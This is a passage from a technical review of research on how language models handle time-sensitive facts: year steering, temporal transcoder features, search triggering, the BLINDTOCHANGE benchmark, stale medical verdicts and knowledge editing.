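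In the two smaller models, a single push worked best at layers 4 to 14 and had little effect at later layers. This may be because the push is applied to the first positions of the prompt, and by the middle layers the later positions have already copied the relevant information from them. Similarly, when van Adrichem and colleagues disabled attention or MLPs at individual positions, verb tense changed most when they did so at the year in early layers or at the final token in later layers.

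Steering can also change a model's answer when the question asks for a date. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) changed the release years that a model gave for songs, films and books. It fitted a curve in three dimensions, with a point for every year, and added the vector for the target year. This had some success in moving answers to within two years of the target. It hardly affected the model's ability to answer with a year, except for targets in the 1950s. A curve could suit years better than one straight direction, which can only move an answer earlier or later.

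### Features for time in general and for single years

In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) looked for the parts of the MLPs that represent the year. A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP but computes its output from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is therefore easier to interpret than the MLP's neurons.

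The researchers used dated questions about sport, politics and culture. Of the features at the year's position in each question, they kept those that most influenced the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, 31 features in layers 4 to 7 were active for every year from 2020 to 2024. For each year, about 40 others reliably responded to that particular year. Some of these also responded to people and events of the time. For example, one feature in layer 7 responded to language about the coronavirus pandemic.

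Govindan and colleagues suppressed the 31 general features by replacing each feature's activation n with −2(1 + n), so an activation of 3 would become −8. This edit, which they call ablation, reverses the activation's sign and increases its size, making it much stronger than setting the activation to zero. The table shows their results averaged over the five years.

| Question and edit | F1 (0 to 1) |
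|---|---|
| Dated question, no edit | 0.91 |
| Dated question, 31 random features reversed | 0.79 |
| Undated question, no edit | 0.49 |
| Dated question, 31 temporal features reversed | 0.38 |

The edit also made the model's answer to the undated question more probable than its answer to the dated one, and editing the random features didn't. So the model uses these temporal features to answer dated questions. But the random set may be too easy a comparison, because the 31 temporal features came from a search for the most influential ones. Random features of similar influence would be a fairer control.

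With the temporal features reversed, the model did worse on a dated question than it normally does with no date, so it wasn't just falling back on its usual undated answer. Govindan and colleagues report that answers from other years between 2010 and 2024 became more probable. Stale recall would probably arise this way if the year had too little effect on the answer. They don't count how many of the new answers named real past holders and how many were invented.

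The same edit had no overall effect on arithmetic and common-sense questions in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, but a large effect in Qwen3-4B. So the features that the edit reversed in Qwen aren't specific to time.

They then tried to steer answers to undated questions towards a year by amplifying that year's 40 or so features, replacing each feature's value n with 5(1 + n). Average F1 rose from 0.06 to 0.16, still below the 0.32 achieved by putting the year in the question. For 2024, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. The paper's text gives the shift in probability from undated to dated answers as 0.002 to 0.011, but in the accompanying table it ranges from zero for 2024 to 0.136 for 2023.

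Govindan and colleagues suggest several reasons. They amplified the features at almost every position in the prompt, which may have added the year to words where it doesn't belong. They also kept the question's request for the most recent answer, and did not change the attention heads that have to carry the year to the answer. The 2025 method avoided two of these problems by adding the year only at the start and, in its most consistent variant, subtracting "recent". Applying the 2025 vector and the transcoder edit to the same model and questions would show which difference matters.

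### Errors with and without the right answer in memory

Steering a model towards a correct answer can work only if it has learned that answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separated errors on answers the model had learned from errors on answers it hadn't, in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers asked each trivia question six times and counted the answer as known if the model was right every time, and as unknown if it was wrong every time. They then reworded the prompts for known answers until some came out wrong. Llama, for example, correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

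For each kind of error, Simhi and colleagues subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, then added the difference in the 48 attention heads that best separated correct from wrong answers. On TriviaQA questions, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors where the model knew the answer and 5% to 7% of those where it didn't.

They see this as confirmation that they sorted the errors correctly, and the gap does appear in all three models and under every type of prompt. But each kind of error had its own steering vector, so part of the gap could come from one vector working better than the other. Applying both vectors to both kinds of error would settle this. Knowing how often a random vector restores the right answer would also help, since a model that answered "polar bear" six times out of six may return to it after almost any disturbance. Some of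 the "unknown" errors also responded to steering, so six wrong answers don't prove that a model has learned nothing.

Neither group corresponds to stale recall. Answering Suga for Japan's prime minister in 2022 would count as an error despite knowledge if the model gave Kishida under another prompt. For Pennsylvania's governor in 2024, the stale answer Wolf and the invented answer Toomey would both count as errors without knowledge, because no prompt or steering vector can draw on news missing from Llama-2's training data. Almost all stale answers and confabulations on drifted questions therefore belong to the same group. Steering could still make the model refuse or name the last officeholder it learned about, but either would require a target other than the correct answer.

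### Steering outdated and invented answers separately

Year steering mostly changes which real holder the model names, and has much less effect on whether it answers. In the 2025 study, Llama-2-13B replied "I don't know" to 110 of 1,000 undated questions, and to 94 when the researchers steered it towards 2022. Fine-tuning reduced the number to 3, so a fine-tuned model might give both more correct answers and more invented ones. The directions in the Alomana study change whether the model answers or refuses, but don't indicate which holder it would name. The Elbadry direction lowers the score of whatever answer the model was about to give, and it isn't clear that it does anything more specific.

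None of these studies steers stale recall and confabulation independently. Elbadry and colleagues came closest. They built a direction from stale answers and also tried it on confabulations. The invented names lost probability in much the same way as the stale ones, so the result doesn't suggest that the two can be controlled independently. They didn't test the reverse, using a direction built from confabulations on stale answers.

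A full test would use two directions, one built by contrasting stale answers with correct answers about similar posts, and the other by contrasting confabulations with correct answers in the same way. Researchers would add each direction to the model's activations, at several strengths, on questions that had produced either kind of error. They would also add random directions of the same length for comparison. They would then count how often the new answer was correct, named another holder of the post, named someone who never held it, or was a refusal. The directions would provide independent control if each mainly changed its own kind of answer.

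The probe that separates stale answers from confabulations gives another direction to try. Suppose we push the activations for NK Lokomotiva in 2026 towards the stale side. If Llama-2 then replaced Bilić with someone who really had coached the club, the direction would affect whether the model retrieves a real coach. If it named another famous Croatian coach who hadn't, that would suggest the probe detects something that doesn't control the answer, perhaps how familiar the club is. The test works only for clubs where the model can name a former coach when asked about an earlier year, because otherwise it has no real name to retrieve.

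## Choosing a remedy once the failure is identified

Steering can only bring out a name that a model has already learned, so a reliable answer about PSG's coach in 2024 has to come from outside Llama-2. The table lists a remedy for each kind of wrong answer.

| Wrong answer | Example for Llama-2 | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronism | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 | State the date; if that fails, search | Experiments with mixed results |
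| Earlier holder of a post that has changed hands since the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of PSG in 2024 | Search | Reasoning |
| Holder at cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 | Search | Reasoning, plus tests of search on recent events |
| Confabulation | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 | Search, or decline to answer | Reasoning, plus tests of refusal on made-up names |

Stating the date can fix an outdated answer only if the model has learned the correct one. Sharp bought Dynabook well before Llama-2's cutoff, so stating the date could help with a question about Dynabook's owner. If the question is who coached PSG in 2024, stating the date could at best change the answer from Tuchel to Galtier, who had also left by then.

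Studies disagree on whether adding a date to the prompt helps. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, a date usually led the model to give the newer answer, but they counted only cases where the model had demonstrably stored that answer. A date made little difference on the questions that Nakshatri and colleagues asked. Every question in the dataset of Elbadry and colleagues includes a year, and the six models still produced 1,903 anachronisms. Adding a date is easy, so it is worth trying first, but it will often fail.

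When a model gives a wrong answer about who holds a post because the holder has changed, it should search, whether the answer is outdated or invented. The distinction matters more when the model has no search tool or the search finds nothing. The model could then add a date to an outdated answer, changing "Wolf" to "Tom Wolf was governor as of September 2022", which is true and still useful. A date wouldn't make an invented answer such as "Bilić" true, so the model should decline to answer. Galeone and colleagues got a small model to refuse more questions about places that don't exist, but they didn't test invented holders of real posts.

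### What a flag is worth

A system needs a detector to decide which questions to look up. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, and the answers to 100 of them have changed since the model's cutoff. If the detector flags 80% of those 100 questions and wrongly flags 20% of the other 900, it makes 80 correct flags and 180 wrong ones, so only 31% of its flags are correct. Of the 740 questions it doesn't flag, 20 (2.7%) have answers that changed.

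If a search always finds the current answer, it is worth running when the chance that the answer has changed, multiplied by the harm of missing the change, exceeds the burden of searching. For a flagged question, a missed change must be at least 3.3 times as bad as running a search (1 / 0.31). For an unflagged one, the ratio must be at least 37. The best policy is therefore never to search when the ratio is below 3.3, to search only flagged questions when it is between 3.3 and 37, and to search every time when it is above 37.

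| Share of answers that have changed | Flags | Flags that are right | Missed changes | Searching only flagged questions is cheapest if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 206 | 8 (4%) | 2 | 26 to 397 searches |
| 10% | 260 | 80 (31%) | 20 | 3.3 to 37 searches |
| 30% | 380 | 240 (63%) | 60 | 1.6 to 10 searches |
| 50% | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 | 1.3 to 5 searches |

The detector is equally good in every row, but whether most of its flags are right depends on what people ask and how old the model is. In the Elbadry dataset, 38% of Llama-2's labelled questions had drifted, compared with 8% of Qwen-2.5's. Ordinary users probably ask about changed facts less often, because the researchers deliberately chose positions whose holders change.

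### Triggering a search with a drift probe

The detector in this example is about as good as the drift probe. If scores for changed and unchanged facts follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of changed facts while wrongly flagging 20% of unchanged ones corresponds to an AUROC of 0.88, and the probe averages 0.89 on the controlled split. It is therefore natural to consider using the probe to trigger searches. The first version of the study claims that this gives comparable accuracy with less retrieval, and refers to its detection section, which compares detectors and runs the test across pairs of models but reports no retrieval experiment. The revised abstract makes no claim about reducing retrieval.

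The dataset's labels suggest that searching only when drift is detected would lower accuracy. A drift trigger would not start a search for wrong answers about facts that haven't changed, and these are the largest group. With a perfect drift detector and a search that always succeeds, Llama-2 would answer 46% of its labelled questions correctly (1,219 corrected answers to drifted questions plus 279 that were already right). Qwen-2.5 would reach only 15%. Running the same search on every question would bring both to 100%.

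Pletenev and colleagues found the same limit in their classifier for changeable questions when they used its estimate to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly on six standard sets of questions. The estimate alone scored an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. Adding it to measures of uncertainty changed the best score on each set by between −0.02 and +0.03. A system therefore needs separate checks for facts that may have changed and facts the model never learned.

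A fair test of the drift probe would compare it with other search triggers, allowing each the same number of searches and measuring the accuracy of the final answers. The other triggers should include token entropy, the classifier from Pletenev and colleagues, and, most importantly, a simple rule based on the year and the type of post.

### How models decide when to search

Other researchers let the model choose how to respond and then measure its choices. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) uses two scores. The first covers questions outside a model's knowledge. It rises when the model acts on the gap, for example by searching and then answering correctly, and falls when the model ignores the gap. The second covers widely known facts. It rises with each correct answer given without a search and falls with each needless search or refusal. Separate scores make sense because the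 right trade-off between them depends on how serious each error is. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues against a universal threshold for when to stop searching. A model can stop early in a casual chat, whereas a medical diagnosis can justify much longer searching.

Training can make a model search far too much. *SAAS* (2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on the outcome, searched on every question they could have answered from memory. The paper's own training method lowered that rate to 60.6% on average. At that rate, a model that knew the answers to all 900 unchanged questions in the example above would still make about 545 needless searches, three times as many as the imaginary detector's 180.

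*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that agents are good at judging when a search isn't needed. It finds that they give better answers to the prompts where they choose not to search, but those prompts may be easier. The paper compares answers with and without the search tool only for prompts where the agents chose to search. It doesn't test the skipped prompts with a search added, so it can't show how many of them got outdated answers.

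### Changes that the user doesn't mention

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested for this kind of omission in *BLINDTOCHANGE*. They collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, and had language models write questions about them. For example, Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. A direct question asks whether she is currently the mayor. An indirect one asks which leaders of major European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities, and an agent that includes Hidalgo in its answer has missed the change.

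For each model, the researchers kept only the indirect questions where it named the outdated person all three times without search. If the model stops naming that person once search is on, the search is the likely reason. They tested eight models from the first half of 2026, each at low and high reasoning effort, on up to 200 events of each type. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at high effort with each provider's own search tool.

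| Model | Deaths, asked directly | Deaths, not mentioned | Offices, asked directly | Offices, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 96.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 | 83.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 34.5 | 89.6 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 91.0 | 74.5 |

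(DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 used only a shared search tool. At high effort, both scored 100% on the direct questions and between 78.5% and 93% on the indirect ones.)

The median gap between direct and indirect questions is 27.5 points for deaths and 15 for offices, and it grows to 40.5 and 18.7 points at low effort. Most of the agents can evidently find a change when asked about it, though getting them to search is harder. Their ability to find changes supports search as the remedy when a model names whoever held an office at its training cutoff.

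Telling a model the date doesn't reliably make it check whether its information is still current. Phukan and colleagues studied the failures with the shared search tool, which records every query. The instructions gave the current date and a knowledge cutoff, and told the model to search whenever a fact might have changed. Claude Opus 4.7 still ran no search on 68% of the indirect questions about deaths at low effort, and on 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right nearly 80% of the time. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths came from not searching or from searching for something unrelated.

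These percentages aren't failure rates for everyday requests. For Claude Opus 4.7, the filter kept only 935 of the 10,390 indirect questions about deaths, the ones where the model most readily gives the outdated name. Every question also involves a real change, so the benchmark never penalises a needless search. GPT-5.4 did best on deaths with the shared tool at high effort, but it ran a median of 16 queries per question. That would be a lot of wasted searching if only 1% of requests involved a change.

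Phukan and colleagues suggest that agents should weigh how likely an assumption is to be out of date against how much the answer depends on it, which is similar to the rule in the example above. Turnover by itself is a poor guide. For example, any one person is unlikely to have died since the cutoff, but if they have, they can't write a foreword or sit on a jury.

A model can find current information and still give an outdated answer. GLM-5.1 retrieved an article reporting the death of the American football player Craig Morton and then recommended him to lead a museum's selection process. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that outdated documents make answers worse even when the search also returns current ones.

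### When the old answer is medical advice

Missing a change can do far more harm in medicine than in a question about football. Vladika and colleagues turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question, into questions with three possible verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had revisited 1,535 of the questions, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them, or one in three. The share falls to 4% when questions reviewed only once are included. If 4% of the questions that patients and doctors ask had changed verdicts, 14% of the flags from the example's detector would be right. If one in three had changed, 67% would be right.

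A change in a medical verdict is less clear-cut than a change of governor. In 2011, a review of long-term antibiotics for preventing repeat urinary infections in children concluded that larger and better trials were needed. The 2019 version found that the drugs may reduce the risk, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against antibiotic resistance. The 2011 verdict was a fair summary of the evidence at the time, but a model that repeats it now is too cautious. This kind of change, from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, is the most common in the dataset.

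Eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 questions. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight have memorised outdated knowledge, but choosing among three verdicts at random would give the outdated one 33% of the time. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 even matched the latest verdicts better than the old ones. The models' explanations are stronger evidence, since they often cite decade-old reviews. The researchers also searched OLMo 2's open training data and found more mentions of older reviews than newer ones.

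Most of the latest verdicts date from before 2023, so the models could have learned them. In that respect the outdated answers resemble anachronisms, and a detector built to find changes after the cutoff would miss most of them. Giving the models the first search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, raised F1 by 3 to 16 points, but the best model still reached only 42 out of 100. The first result can be old or irrelevant, and Vladika and colleagues recommend ranking documents by date and quality. The study doesn't measure harm to patients, but if a wrong answer could affect treatment, looking for the latest review every time is a safer default than searching only when a detector flags an answer.

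### Overwriting the old fact

Developers can also change the model itself, by retraining it on newer text or by editing the weights that store a particular fact. Either could update the model's answer for Pennsylvania's governor from Wolf to Shapiro, making the search unnecessary. But a careless edit could also make the model name Shapiro for 2018, when Wolf was governor. Developers could easily check for this error by asking the model who was governor in 2018 and in 2024, both before and after the edit.

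The evidence is better for a different side effect, in which an edited model recalls the new fact but doesn't update other facts that depend on it. Phukan and colleagues describe this result on two benchmarks, MQuAKE (2023) and RippleEdits (2024). A model could therefore learn that Shapiro is governor and still name Wolf when asked who can sign a Pennsylvania bill. A 2026 benchmark, IMPRINTBENCH, compares methods that change the weights with methods that put the new fact in the prompt. It tests six abilities, including whether a model applies an update that isn't mentioned in the question, and every method fails at least one.

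Retraining may still make searches better targeted. Phukan and colleagues speculate that a model trained on reports of an upcoming election would be more likely to check who won. Even without the result, those reports would indicate that the officeholder named in the model's training data might have been replaced.
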